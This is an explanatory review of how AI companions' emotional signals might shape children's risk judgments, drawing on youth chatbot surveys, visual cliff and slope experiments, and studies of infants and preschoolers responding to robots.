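# How AI companions' emotional signals shape children's judgments of risk

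## What are AI companions, and why might their emotions matter to a child facing a risk?

An AI companion is a chatbot, talking toy or social robot that holds conversations and presents itself as a friend or character. Children talk to companions for fun and for company, and some also ask them what to do. Suppose a seven-year-old girl is standing on a garden wall, holding a talking toy. She has never jumped from this wall and cannot decide whether to try. She asks the toy, and it answers in a bright voice, "Ooh, jumping is so much fun!"

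If her father had been standing on the grass, she would probably have looked at his face. Psychologists call this social referencing, which means using someone else's emotional reaction to decide how to respond to something uncertain. It is much less clear whether a child uses a toy's cheerful voice in the same way.

### How social referencing works

*Social Referencing*, a teaching module from the University of Washington institute I-LABS, describes a toddler at the top of a slide that looks steeper than any he has been on. He checks his caregiver's face. He will probably go down if the caregiver looks reassuring and stay where he is if the caregiver looks afraid.

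Social referencing requires three things. First, the child has to be uncertain, since a child who already knows the answer has no reason to look to an adult. I-LABS notes that a toddler stops checking after a few good runs down the slide. Similarly, a girl who had jumped from the same wall all summer would not consult anybody. Second, the child has to read a signal, such as a smile or a sharp tone. Third, she has to link that signal to the right object. If her father gasps because he has dropped a cup, and she thinks he is reacting to the wall, she may wrongly conclude that the wall is dangerous. Social referencing develops only once children can share attention to an object with an adult, which makes sense because children follow an adult's gaze to find out what the adult is reacting to. Much of what psychologists know about social referencing comes from experiments with infants, the most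 famous of which took place at the edge of an apparent drop called the visual cliff.

An emotional signal is a facial expression, tone of voice, gesture or emotionally worded phrase that conveys a feeling about something, whether or not the sender feels it. Researchers can therefore study how a toy's frightened voice affects a child without settling whether the toy can be frightened.

Emotional signals, unlike factual statements, are neither true nor false, though they can be badly out of proportion to the danger. The girl can look down to check "There are paving stones under the wall," but she can't check "Ooh!" in the same way. Ordinary speech mixes facts and feelings. "That's really high!" tells the girl about the wall and also expresses alarm. To find out whether the alarm influenced her, a researcher has to keep the information the same and change only the feeling.

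A second distinction is between a child's risk judgment, which is her estimate of how likely and how bad harm would be, and her risk-taking, which is choosing an action that may bring harm or loss. The girl may think she is quite likely to twist her ankle but jump anyway because her brother is watching. She may also think the jump is harmless but climb down because lunch is ready. This gap is well known in adolescents. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, a synthesis of research and expert consultation on people aged 13 to 18, Neugnot-Cerioli (2026) reports that teenagers can reason well in neutral settings but appear more prone to take risks when social feedback, strong emotion or an immediate reward is in play. A cheering toy might therefore lead a child to jump off the wall without changing her estimate of the danger. Researchers who only asked children how dangerous the wall looked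 would miss this effect.

### Three kinds of companion

Chatbots run in an app or on a website, and their emotional signals are mostly text, such as "Oh no, be careful!", an exclamation mark or an emoji. Internet Matters' *Me, myself and AI* (2025) explains that older chatbots picked their replies from a list that a developer had written. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from huge amounts of human writing and generates a reply to fit the conversation. Developers then tune the model for a purpose, such as homework help or friendship, and try to steer it away from harmful content. The warmth of a reply comes from both the way people write to one another and the developers' tuning. Some products add a synthetic voice or an animated character. On the companion app Replika, users choose the avatar, voice and personality traits, so a user can settle on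 an always upbeat character long before any danger comes up.

A talking toy lets a child hug the thing they are talking to. The simplest toys play recorded phrases. In a toy that uses a language model, software typically turns the child's speech into text, the model generates a reply, and a voice synthesiser reads it aloud. The synthesiser has its own settings for pitch, pace and brightness, which the manufacturer may fix once to suit the character. In that case, the model could produce a sensible warning about the wall, and the girl would hear it in the same cheerful voice as a joke.

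A social robot is a physical robot built to interact through speech, gaze, gesture or expression. It can widen its eyes, lean back or turn towards an object, and designers commonly script these movements in advance. They draw a frightened face or program a recoil, then write a rule for when it should appear. Whether the robot's display of fear indicates real danger therefore depends on that rule. If a language model generates the speech while a script controls the face, the robot's words and expression can also conflict.

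The boundary between AI companions and other chatbots is loose. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Australia's online safety regulator, sorts products by their marketing. Companies sell companions such as Character.AI as sources of friendship or emotional support, and assistants such as ChatGPT as tools for tasks. Neugnot-Cerioli looks at behaviour instead, arguing that a general chatbot can become a companion in private. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) also counts general assistants as companions when young people use them for company or support.

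When a child has a question about danger, how an AI behaves is a better guide to whether it counts as a companion than how it is sold. In the Australian survey, 46% of assistant users had asked an assistant for personal advice, for example about their health, while 28% of companion users had asked a companion. The second figure is based on only 77 children, so the gap may not be exact. Still, a definition limited to products sold as friends would leave out much of the advice children seek from AI.

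### What the machine knows about the wall

The father on the grass can see the wall, the wet moss on top of it, the paving stones and his daughter's sandals, and he remembers how she landed last time. If he looks alarmed, it is probably because of the wall.

A text chatbot has no information about the wall except what the child tells it. The question "Should I jump off the wall?" leaves out the height and the landing, and a seven-year-old is unlikely to mention them unasked. A toy with a microphone but no camera has the same limitation. The model may generate a follow-up question or a general caution that would suit any wall. It may also generate "jumping is so much fun", because cheerful words often follow the word "jump" in children's stories and games. The girl has no way to tell these cases apart, and she will naturally assume the answer is about the wall she asked about. A camera would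 help only if the system used the picture to assess the danger and matched its tone to that assessment.

A child may reasonably connect an AI toy's excitement to the thing she asked about, even when the two are unrelated. This mismatch is rare with an attentive parent.

### How many children use companions, and how many follow their advice

Estimates of how many young people have used AI companions range from 8% to 72%, and differing definitions probably account for much of the spread. Common Sense Media (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* reports that 72% had used a companion at least once, but cites the researcher Jacqueline Nesi's caution that some may have counted any chatbot. In early 2026, Herbert and colleagues asked 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17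 which named products they had used, then classified the products as companions or assistants themselves. They found that 8% had ever used a companion, including 6% of those aged 10 to 12, while 78% had used an assistant. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

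Children well below the usual minimum age of 13 now use chatbots of all kinds. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, draws on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had 36% of the nine-year-olds. In March, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) put chatbot use in the same age group at 58%. The October survey appears to have asked about use in free time, which could explain its lower figure. In Britain, Internet Matters found that 71% of children used at least one chatbot in May 2026, up from 64% a year earlier.

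Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* describes a Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, 64% of whom had used a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) reports the same share, and a much smaller share who had used one for emotional support or advice. The surveys' questions about advice differ so much in wording that their results are best presented side by side.

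| Survey | Who answered | Kind of advice | Share who had sought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters | UK, 1,000 aged 9–17, April–May 2025 | Any advice | 23% of chatbot users |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 1,950 aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | What to do in a situation | 33% of assistant or companion users; 29% at ages 10–12 |
| Common Sense Media | US, 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Health or body, including information | 57% of AI users; 42% at ages 9–12 |
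| Pew Research Center | US teenagers, published February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 12% of all teenagers |
| Gault, on Gallup's survey | 16 countries, over 16,000 aged 15–22, published November 2026 | Any advice | 68% of respondents |

It is harder to tell whether children then do what the chatbot suggests. Internet Matters found that 40% of the British children who used chatbots had no concerns about following their advice, and another 36% were unsure whether they should be concerned. But a child can hold either attitude without ever having followed a chatbot's advice. American teenagers seem warier. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that half of those in the 2025 companion survey do not trust the information or advice companions give.

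*How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence closer to behaviour, from a survey of chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France at the end of 2025. Of those who had acted on a chatbot's advice, 79% in the US, 81% in Brazil and 58% in France said it had made their situation better, and no more than 4% in any country said it had made it worse. These are teenagers' own judgments on matters such as daily routines, relationships and college plans, where bad outcomes are slow to appear, so they are weak evidence about physical risks such as climbing a wall. The survey's finding on reliance is more relevant to a child who hesitates. In the US, 49% of daily users agreed that they feel the need to consult a chatbot before making decisions, compared with 18% of less frequent users. Heavy use may create this habit,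 or hesitant teenagers may be more likely to become heavy users.

In the March survey by Common Sense Media, most children (73%) said they would take a question about their health or body to a trusted adult, while 12% would ask a chatbot first. Among daily AI users, 27% would ask a chatbot first. Only 35% of all the children surveyed knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones.

There is also some evidence that the replies affect how children feel. Herbert and colleagues found that 62% of young users had ever felt reassured or proved right by an assistant or companion, and 20% had felt worried or anxious. About 4% recalled one suggesting it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. These figures are self-reports from an online panel, and they do not show that the reassurance was misplaced.

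Parents may not know that their child asked the question. Only 43% of the Australian children who had used a companion had a parent who knew they had used one. Berkane and colleagues compared 1,628 Reddit posts from teenagers' and parents' forums. They found emotional support and advice in 31% of the teenagers' posts on AI companions and 19% of the parents'. They suggest that such conversations leave little for a parent to notice.

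The girl on the wall is younger than anyone in these surveys, whose youngest respondents were nine. Herbert and colleagues also left out talking toys like hers, counting only apps and online services and excluding even home assistants such as Alexa. The surveys show that many older children take personal questions to machines, but evidence about a seven-year-old with a talking toy has to come from experiments. We need to know whether children use a machine's emotional signals when they are unsure if something is dangerous, and whether those signals match the actual danger.

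## How do other people's emotions change what a child thinks is dangerous?

At 10 to 14 months, babies begin using adults' emotional signals to decide how to treat unfamiliar things, according to *Exposure to Parents' Negative Emotions* (Aktar and Bögels, 2017), a review of how anxiety and depression pass from parents to children. By then most babies can crawl and some can walk, so they can reach stairs and the edges of beds. Several of the most informative experiments place a baby near a drop and have the mother react to it.

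### The visual cliff

A visual cliff is a raised table whose surface appears to drop away partway across. Safety glass continues over the drop, so a baby who crawls onto it cannot fall. Sorce and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, set the apparent drop at 30 cm because infants in pilot sessions had paused at that depth and looked to their mothers. They then gave 12-month-old crawlers two minutes each to cross while their mothers stood silently at the far side, each holding one facial expression.

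When the mother looked happy, 74% of the babies crossed the drop, and none crossed when she looked afraid. Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues (2008) report in *When Infants Take Mothers' Advice* that 73% crossed when she looked interested and 11% when she looked angry. About a third crossed when she looked sad. Walle, Reschke and colleagues (2017) point out in *Infant Differential Behavioral Responding to Discrete Emotions* that sadness is an odd reaction to a drop, so the babies may not have known how to interpret it.

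Sorce and colleagues also made the drop look shallow, and a mother's fear had little effect on babies who could see that the floor was safe. I-LABS's *Visual Cliff Experiment* reports that nearly 75% of these babies never looked at their caregiver, and those who looked and saw a fearful face crossed anyway.

Three decades later, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, reviewed the experiment's weaknesses. It used a single height and assumed that every baby would find it ambiguous. Later work with real drops found that the deepest drop a 12-month-old crawler can manage ranges from 6 to 23 cm, so the experiment's 30 cm height was probably too much for most of the babies, and they may have known it. Each baby had only one trial, because babies soon learn that the glass will hold them, so researchers could not compare how the same baby responded to a happy face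 and a fearful one. About 40% of the infants dropped out, perhaps because a mother's frozen expression is itself upsetting. Most babies did not look at their mothers before they crossed.

None of the 17 babies in the fear group reached their mothers, but 11 went over the brink before turning back. Sorce and colleagues counted those 11 as having avoided the drop, though they would have fallen without the glass. Since they did turn back, the fearful face probably had some effect, but it didn't reliably stop babies at the edge, as people usually say it did.

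The effect of the happy face is less certain. Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues describe a 1987 study with a slightly shallower drop, 25.7 cm, in which 63% of 12-month-olds did not cross even though their mothers looked happy. In a 2004 study by Vaish and Striano, babies who saw a positive face took an average of 215 seconds to cross, longer than the whole trial in the original experiment. This matters for AI companions because people worry that a cheerful toy will coax a child into something dangerous.

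Karasik and colleagues note that later research found mothers' voices especially important in getting babies to cross. The mothers in the 1985 study were silent, so their facial expressions may have been a weaker signal than their voices would have been. If so, a talking toy with a fixed plastic face can still give the stronger signal.

### Real slopes and real drops

Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and their colleagues at New York University built a carpeted walkway to use instead of the glass. Its middle section tilted in steps of two degrees, and an experimenter walked beside each child to catch falls. For the 2008 study, they tested 24 toddlers aged 18 months, most of whom had been walking for several months.

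The researchers first found how steep a slope each toddler could walk down. They made the slope 6° steeper after a successful walk and 4° shallower after two failures or refusals in a row. After about 31 trials on average, they had found the child's borderline slope, the steepest one that he or she could walk down at least two times in three. Borderline slopes ranged from 12° to 40°, so a slope that was easy for one toddler was impossible for another. Testing every child at a single height, as on the visual cliff, would not have shown these differences.

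In the second phase, the researchers took away the toys and cereal they had used as bait and left the persuading to the mother. In one block of trials, she encouraged her child to walk down the walkway, using whatever words, facial expressions and gestures came naturally. In another, she discouraged the child as if the walkway were a sheet of ice. The researchers told her to ignore how steep the walkway was.

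On borderline slopes, the toddlers tried to walk down on 74% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 27% when their mothers discouraged them. On slopes 10° shallower or 10° steeper, their mothers' advice made no reliable difference. The toddlers walked down the shallower slopes, and on the steeper ones they mostly slid down or stayed at the top. Yet they evidently noticed the advice, because across all the slopes they took about 10 seconds to decide when their mothers discouraged them and about 4 when their mothers encouraged them.

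The researchers also checked whether the mothers had ignored the slope when giving their signals. They showed 18 members of the laboratory short clips of the mothers, with the child and the walkway edited out. The viewers could tell encouragement from discouragement 89% of the time, but they guessed the slope's risk no better than chance. The mothers' signals therefore carried no information about the danger. This did the toddlers little harm on slopes they could judge for themselves. On borderline slopes, which they could not judge, the toddlers largely followed the signals. These slopes accounted for 45% of all failed attempts to walk down.

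A toy that tells a girl on a wall that jumping is fun would be in the same position as these mothers, except that nobody would be walking beside her.

The range of situations in which children take advice can also change. Karasik and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers put 18-month-olds in slippery Teflon-soled shoes. Toddlers can usually manage slopes of 0° to 15°, but the shoes made these slopes uncertain, and the children now followed their mothers' advice on them. They noticed the change in their own ability and relied more on their mothers.

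New walkers have not yet learned to do this. *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues, 2008) compared 26 crawlers with 25 walkers, all 12 months old. The two groups had similar amounts of crawling experience, but the walkers had been walking for little more than a month on average. The crawlers attempted only slopes within their ability when their mothers encouraged them, and sometimes refused even safe slopes when their mothers discouraged them. The new walkers attempted an impossible 50° slope on 75% of trials when encouraged, and on more than half even when discouraged.

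Experience in one posture does not seem to carry over to the next. In an earlier study that Adolph and colleagues describe, babies avoided a risky 36° slope when they started on hands and knees but fell down it when they started on their feet. They switched back and forth from one trial to the next.

Karasik and colleagues found much the same at a real drop that they could adjust from 0 to 90 cm. When the drop was 6 cm beyond what new walkers could manage, they tried to walk over it on 55% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 64% when their mothers discouraged them. At 90 cm, higher than the babies were tall, the figures were 45% and 30%. Only ten new walkers took part, so the percentages are rough, but six of them tried to walk off the highest drop at least once. Experienced crawlers and walkers rarely attempted either drop, whatever their mothers did.

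Karasik and colleagues suggest that new walkers fail to recognise that they don't know what to do. If they had felt unsure, they would have used their mothers' advice at every height. Children therefore need some experience before they feel the uncertainty that prompts social referencing. An older child on a first bicycle could have the same problem, though these studies did not test this.

Mothers in the slope and drop studies, unlike those in the visual cliff work, could say "It's steep" or "You'll fall" while looking worried, so their messages combined emotion with facts and orders. The studies also had no condition in which the mother stayed neutral. The gap between 74% and 27% shows that the message as a whole mattered, but it doesn't separate the effect of encouragement from that of warning, or the effect of the mother's emotion from that of her words.

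### Feelings without instructions

Experiments with toys isolate the effect of emotion better. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) describe the standard version, in which a baby sees a strange object and the mother reacts to it with a set expression. She doesn't touch the object or tell the baby what to do. By 12 months, babies will play with the object after a positive expression, but after a negative one they wait longer, touch it less, or both.

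Aktar and Bögels report that negative signals have more influence than positive ones at this age. One possible explanation, which they cite from Vaish and colleagues, is that babies first need to see plenty of happy faces for a frightened one to stand out as new. Aktar and Bögels also found some evidence that babies who see more negative emotion from a parent pay less attention to negative expressions on other faces. Alarm may therefore influence a child less if the child sees it constantly.

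Young babies seem to learn little from a negative emotional signal except that it is negative. Walle and colleagues describe an experiment in which 17-month-olds played less with a toy that had frightened an adult than with one that had made the adult sad, while 13-month-olds treated the two toys alike. In their own study, Walle and colleagues tested children of 16, 19 and 24 months. Unfamiliar adults reacted with joy, sadness, fear, anger or disgust to a broken toy or to something hidden in a box, and the 24-month-olds distinguished most clearly between the emotions.

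Some emotional signals attract a child's attention without changing what the child does. Rutkowska, Mermier and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve-Month-Olds' Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, showed 54 babies videos of actors moving bath toys into a box. The actors' faces were hidden, so only their movements conveyed happiness or a negative emotion (fear or disgust). When given the toys afterwards, the babies looked longer at those the actors had moved happily but touched both kinds for the same amount of time, so measuring only looking would have suggested that the signal worked.

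It is also unclear why a child avoids an object after an adult reacts badly to it. She may take the reaction as information, as if the adult had told her that the object was bad. Or she may catch the adult's mood and avoid the object because she feels uneasy. *Expanding Simulation Models of Emotional Understanding* describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds avoided an object and showed more negative expressions after an actor reacted badly to it. That fits the second explanation, though a baby who had understood the message might well look unhappy too. The difference would matter for an AI toy. A child who knew that the toy could not see the wall would have good reason to disregard its reaction, but its tone might still make her excited or nervous.

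The evidence that other people's fear has lasting effects on a child is much weaker than the evidence that it makes her hesitate briefly. Researchers in these experiments typically watch the child play for about half a minute, which is too short to show whether she has learned a lasting fear. Aktar and Bögels consider whether repeated exposure to a parent's fear could teach her one over months. Anxious parents express more fear, and their children are more likely to develop anxiety. But these children also inherit some of their parents' genes, and some babies are temperamentally wary of anything new. Aktar and Bögels treat exposure as one of several reasons anxiety runs in families, and say researchers still know little about how much each contributes.

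### Strangers, siblings and friends

Babies can learn to avoid an object from a stranger's reaction to it. Rutkowska and colleagues describe a study by Mumme and Fernald in which babies watched an actor on video respond to objects with her face and voice. Twelve-month-olds then avoided an object the actor had reacted to negatively, but 10-month-olds did not. Toddlers also respond to emotions directed at someone else. *Playtime proves toddlers pick up third-party emotions*, in University of Washington Magazine, describes a study in which 18-month-olds watched one adult play with a toy and another respond with anger or indifference. The toddlers changed their own play according to the reaction they saw.

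Babies may still prefer some strangers to others. In *Social information guides infants' selection of foods*, Shutts, Kinzler and colleagues showed 12-month-olds films of two unfamiliar women eating. The babies tended to choose the food that a cheerful speaker of their own language had endorsed.

Other children are a less predictable influence. In *Toddlers' Understanding of Peers' Emotions*, Nichols, Svetlova and Brownell adapted Mumme and Fernald's method, replacing the adult with a six-year-old girl. She described odd household objects, such as a hose adaptor, in plain terms ("it is made out of plastic") while her face and voice expressed happiness, fear or neutral interest. Her words gave the children no reason to avoid the objects, so any effect had to come from the emotion.

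The 12-month-olds played less with an object after the girl had shown either happiness or fear towards it than after she had shown neutral interest. The 18-month-olds showed no clear pattern. The two-year-olds played with a toy for 11 seconds on average after the girl had shown fear of it, compared with 6 seconds after she had shown neutral interest. Social referencing would predict the opposite, but only 11 two-year-olds saw the fearful version and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10), so this is weak evidence that toddlers find another child's fear intriguing. In an earlier thesis, Nichols (2008) reported that two-year-olds touched both toys more after either emotion, as if seeing an excited older child had made them livelier in general.

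One result did look like ordinary social referencing. Children with siblings, whatever their age, played less with the toy that the girl feared. They may have had more practice reading other children's faces, or may have learned at home to take an older child's alarm seriously.

In physical play, children tend to take more risks around other children. *Parent perceived barriers and facilitators of children's adventurous play in Britain* cites several studies in which children made choices with a greater chance of injury when siblings or peers were present. Some children said that they took risks to fit in. The British parents in the study, however, saw older siblings and friends as a help to adventurous play, possibly because somebody would be there if a child got hurt. These findings show that company changes what children do, but not how much of the change comes from the feelings that others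 express. A girl may jump because her brother cheers or dares her to, or just because she wants to impress him.

### How older children judge risks

Evidence on older children's risk judgments, as opposed to their actions, comes mainly from a study of visitors to the Science Museum in London. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015) asked 563 people aged 8 to 59 to rate everyday dangers, such as climbing on a roof or cycling without a helmet, on a slider from low risk (0) to high risk (10). Participants then saw a second rating for two seconds, supposedly from a group of adults or teenagers but randomly generated by a computer, and rated the same situation again.

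Everybody moved towards the number they had seen, and the youngest moved furthest.

| Age | Average shift, as a share of the gap between own rating and the group's |
|---|---|
| 8–11 | 33% |
| 12–14 | 27% |
| 15–18 | 18% |
| 19–25 | 12% |
| 26–59 | 7% |

A ten-year-old who rated the risk of climbing on a roof at 5, then saw that someone else had rated it 8, would raise their rating to about 6, while a forty-year-old would barely change theirs.

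Children aged 8 to 11 initially rated the situations as riskier (6.2 on average) than any older group did. They had little reason to please the people whose ratings they saw, since they had never met them and did not expect to. Knoll and colleagues think that the children may really have reconsidered the danger, and that older people kept closer to their own ratings because they had more experience of similar situations. That would match the slope studies, in which toddlers took less advice when they could judge for themselves. But the museum study could not rule out conformity, which means changing one's answer to match others without being asked to.

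Knoll, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, repeated the experiment with 590 new visitors. Social influence again fell from childhood to the middle teens, but this time there was no clear further decline into adulthood. Children changed their ratings more than adults did, whether the group rated a situation as more or less dangerous than they had. So reassurance can lower a child's estimate of a risk, even though alarm seems to influence babies more than reassurance does.

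It is less clear whose opinion counts most. In the first study, 12- to 14-year-olds moved more towards teenagers' ratings than adults' ratings, while younger children favoured adults. In the second, the difference among 12- to 14-year-olds was not significant. A brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development* (Knoll, Gaule and colleagues, 2020), found that girls of that age moved more towards adults' ratings than teenagers' ratings, and that they adjusted their ratings more than women in their twenties did. Younger people were influenced more in all three studies, but only the first supports the idea that young teenagers trust one another over adults about danger.

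The second study also found that children aged 8 to 11 were more influenced by teenagers than by adults when the group's risk rating was higher than their own. Knoll and colleagues suggest that children expect teenagers to be reckless, so they take notice when even teenagers think something is dangerous. If they are right, children give more weight to a warning from someone who rarely gives one. The same might be true of a warning from a toy that is nearly always cheerful, if the child treats the toy as having opinions.

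Children in these studies saw other people's risk ratings as numbers on a slider, not their emotional reactions, so the results show how easily children's risk judgments change but not what emotion adds. The studies also didn't test what the children would do in real danger. Knoll and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which adolescents took more driving risks with friends than alone, while adults aged 24 and over did not. Yet in the 2015 museum study, teenagers aged 15 to 18 gave risk ratings about as high as adults did. Having a friend in the car may therefore change how a teenager drives without changing how dangerous the teenager thinks it is.

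### When a signal is likely to matter

A seven-year-old deciding whether to jump off a wall is older than the toddlers on the slopes and younger than the youngest museum visitors, so any prediction about her is an extrapolation. An adult's cheerful "Go on!" should have the most effect if the wall is close to the limit of what she can jump from. If the wall is very low or very high, she will probably rely on her own judgment.

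This protects her only from dangers she can recognise. The toddlers in Teflon shoes could tell that their footing had changed. But if she hasn't noticed that the moss on top of the wall is slippery, the jump may look easy and she will have no reason to check anyone's face. Someone would then have to warn her without being asked, and the new walkers who went over the edge despite their mothers' protests suggest that even this might fail. A child with more experience of wet walls would be more likely to hesitate and listen.

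Who gives the signal also matters, but it doesn't have to be someone the child knows. One-year-olds responded to a stranger on a screen, and schoolchildren changed their minds because of a number from people they would never meet. The children believed all of these sources were human. A talking toy can sound as pleased or alarmed as an adult, but a child may not think it knows whether a wall is dangerous.

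## Do infants and young children look to machines for guidance?

Researchers have studied parts of social referencing with robots, mostly in babies and preschoolers, but do not seem to have tested the whole process. Babies watch a robot's face and often look where it looks, though they usually learn less from its gaze than from a person's. When something puzzles young children during a session with a robot, they tend to look at an adult in the room.

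### Following a robot's gaze

To work out what someone is reacting to, a baby usually has to follow that person's gaze, and babies respond to a robot's eyes months before they begin social referencing. *Robots' eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which 114 infants aged 6 to 8 months saw a person, a small humanoid robot called Nao and a vase. The babies' smile muscles became more active when either the person or the robot looked straight at them. Their hearts slowed more when either one looked away, which suggests closer attention. The vase had no eyes, so the researchers could not tell whether the babies were responding to the robot's humanlike behaviour or just to its eyes.

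In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants*, Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) tested what makes a baby look where a robot looks. Sixty-four 18-month-olds each sat on a parent's lap, facing a metallic robot 50 cm tall. Some babies first watched an adult play with the robot, which touched its torso when she asked where its tummy was and copied her when she raised an arm. The adult then left the room, and the robot turned its head four times towards one of two objects, each about a metre from the baby.

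Of the 16 babies who had watched this game, 13 followed the robot's gaze, compared with 3 of 16 who had watched the adult play the same game with a robot that never moved. The other two groups fell in between. Seven of 16 babies followed the robot's gaze after it had moved while the adult sat still, and 9 of 16 did so after the robot and the adult had moved out of step with each other. The robot looked the same in all four groups and made the same movements in three of them, so neither its shape nor its movement can fully explain the results. Meltzoff and colleagues concluded that babies who saw the robot respond to someone took this as evidence that it could see.

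These counts make the babies' gaze-following look more consistent than it was. A baby counted as a follower if she looked at the correct object on just one of the four trials, which could easily happen by chance. The researchers also calculated a stricter score that subtracted looks at the wrong object. The babies who had watched the game averaged 0.56 out of a possible 4, and they were the only group to score reliably above zero. The group with the motionless robot may also have scored lower because, unlike in the other groups, the robot never raised its arms during the test to regain the babies' attention.

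Babies have followed other robots without first seeing them play with an adult, so such a demonstration is not always necessary. It may still make children more likely to follow a talking toy. A child who has often watched the toy respond to her family may think it is more aware of its surroundings than it is.

### Learning from what a robot looks at

Infants can follow a robot's gaze without learning from it as they do from a person's. *Do the Eyes Have It?* (Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders, 2021), a review of research on gaze and early language, describes experiments by Yuko Okumura and her colleagues in Japan. Twelve-month-olds followed the gaze of both a person and a robot, but they expected an object to appear only where the person had looked. They also took in more about an object when a person had looked at it, but not when a robot had. In another experiment in the review, 18-month-olds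 followed a robot's gaze but learned the names of new objects only from a person.

Babies with a few more months' experience of people still seem to get more guidance from a person's gaze than from a robot's. Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, tracked the eyes of 32 babies as they watched videos of a person or a robot looking either at an object or in the opposite direction, then moving a hand towards the object. The babies found both faces interesting and looked at them for longer after eye contact. They looked at the object sooner when the person had looked at it first, but the robot's gaze made no difference to how soon they looked.

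By preschool age, children can say what they think a look means. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) showed 58 Italian children aged three to five (average age about five) videos in which a girl or a robot silently made eye contact for four seconds, then looked at one of two objects, such as a flag and a broom. The children said which object the girl or robot liked and which one they liked themselves. On average, they chose the object the girl had looked at 1.95 times out of 3 and the one the robot had looked at 1.53 times, compared with the 1.5 expected from guessing.

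The children's own preferences did not follow anyone's gaze, human or robot, so this is weak evidence that children resist robots in particular. A look from a stranger on a screen may not be enough to change what a five-year-old likes.

The children also answered questions about what the girl and the robot could think, feel and sense. They credited the robot with nearly as many thoughts and pleasant feelings as the girl. The widest gap was in the senses, where the robot averaged 1.14 out of 2 and the girl 1.53. The researchers did not test whether this explained the main result, but it would make sense for children to learn little from a robot's gaze if they doubt it can see.

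Babies respond differently to human and robot gaze, perhaps because they have a mechanism for understanding gaze that works only with humans, or perhaps because they have seen thousands of human looks and hardly any robot ones. If experience is the reason, children who grow up with social robots should become more responsive to them. Manzi and colleagues describe a study in which adults could tell from a robot's gaze which object it preferred, so people do acquire this ability at some point. Researchers could give babies repeated sessions with a robot to see whether experience alone produces this ability.

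### When the robot speaks

Most of these robots were silent or said very little, whereas AI companions talk. In *Can infants use robot gaze for object learning?*, Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues repeated the earlier work with a robot that spoke while it looked at an object. This time, 12-month-olds paid more attention to that object than to the other one and showed signs of learning more about it. A few spoken words apparently made the robot's gaze useful to them.

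Toddlers also notice whether a machine's speech is relevant. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviews 29 studies of robots with children under three. In one of them, two-year-olds talked with a toy robot and were more likely to continue a topic when its replies were relevant. A talking toy with painted eyes cannot look at anything, but a child can use the conversation to work out what it is talking about. The girl on the wall does not need to follow her toy's gaze to connect its excitement to the jump.

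Older experiments may underestimate how much children would rely on a modern talking toy. In 24 of the 29 studies that Flatebø and colleagues reviewed, the robot performed pre-programmed behaviours. A toy with a language model can respond to almost anything a child says, which gives the child more reason to treat it as a partner. Toddlers were more likely to imitate a robot if they had interacted with it more beforehand, though they still imitated people more often.

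Even so, children can learn from a robot without preferring it to a person. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), presented at a conference, reports an experiment in which three-year-olds hesitated to side with an accurate robot over an inaccurate human, while five-year-olds sided with accurate robots.

### Whom children check with

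In the gaze experiments, the researchers chose when the robot gave a signal, but a child on a wall has to decide for herself whom to look at. Two experiments compared how often children looked to an adult while working with a robot and while working with a person.

Tolksdorf, Crawshaw and Rohlfing (2021), in *Comparing the Effects of a Different Social Partner (Social Robot vs. Human)*, invited 20 German children aged four and five to four sessions over two weeks. Eleven learned new colour words, such as "quince yellow", from a Nao robot controlled by an experimenter. The other nine learned them from an unfamiliar woman who told the same story with the same gestures. A parent, instructed not to talk, sat beside each child. The researchers counted how often the children looked at their parents.

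| Session | Looks per minute, with the robot | Looks per minute, with the woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1, learning | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 2, learning | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 3, learning | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 3, memory test | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 4, memory test | 3.4 | 0.7 |

The children with the robot looked at their parents about four to six times as often as the other group did. The researchers expected these looks to become less frequent as the children got used to the situation, but found no reliable decline. The sample was small, but the difference between the groups was large in every session.

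Tolksdorf and colleagues call all these looks social referencing, but the children looked up for different reasons. Some did so to share their delight when the robot pointed at something or when they remembered a word. Others looked up because the robot had taken too long to reply. The researchers did not analyse the parents' facial expressions or whether the children acted on them, so the study cannot show that the children used their parents' emotions to decide what to do.

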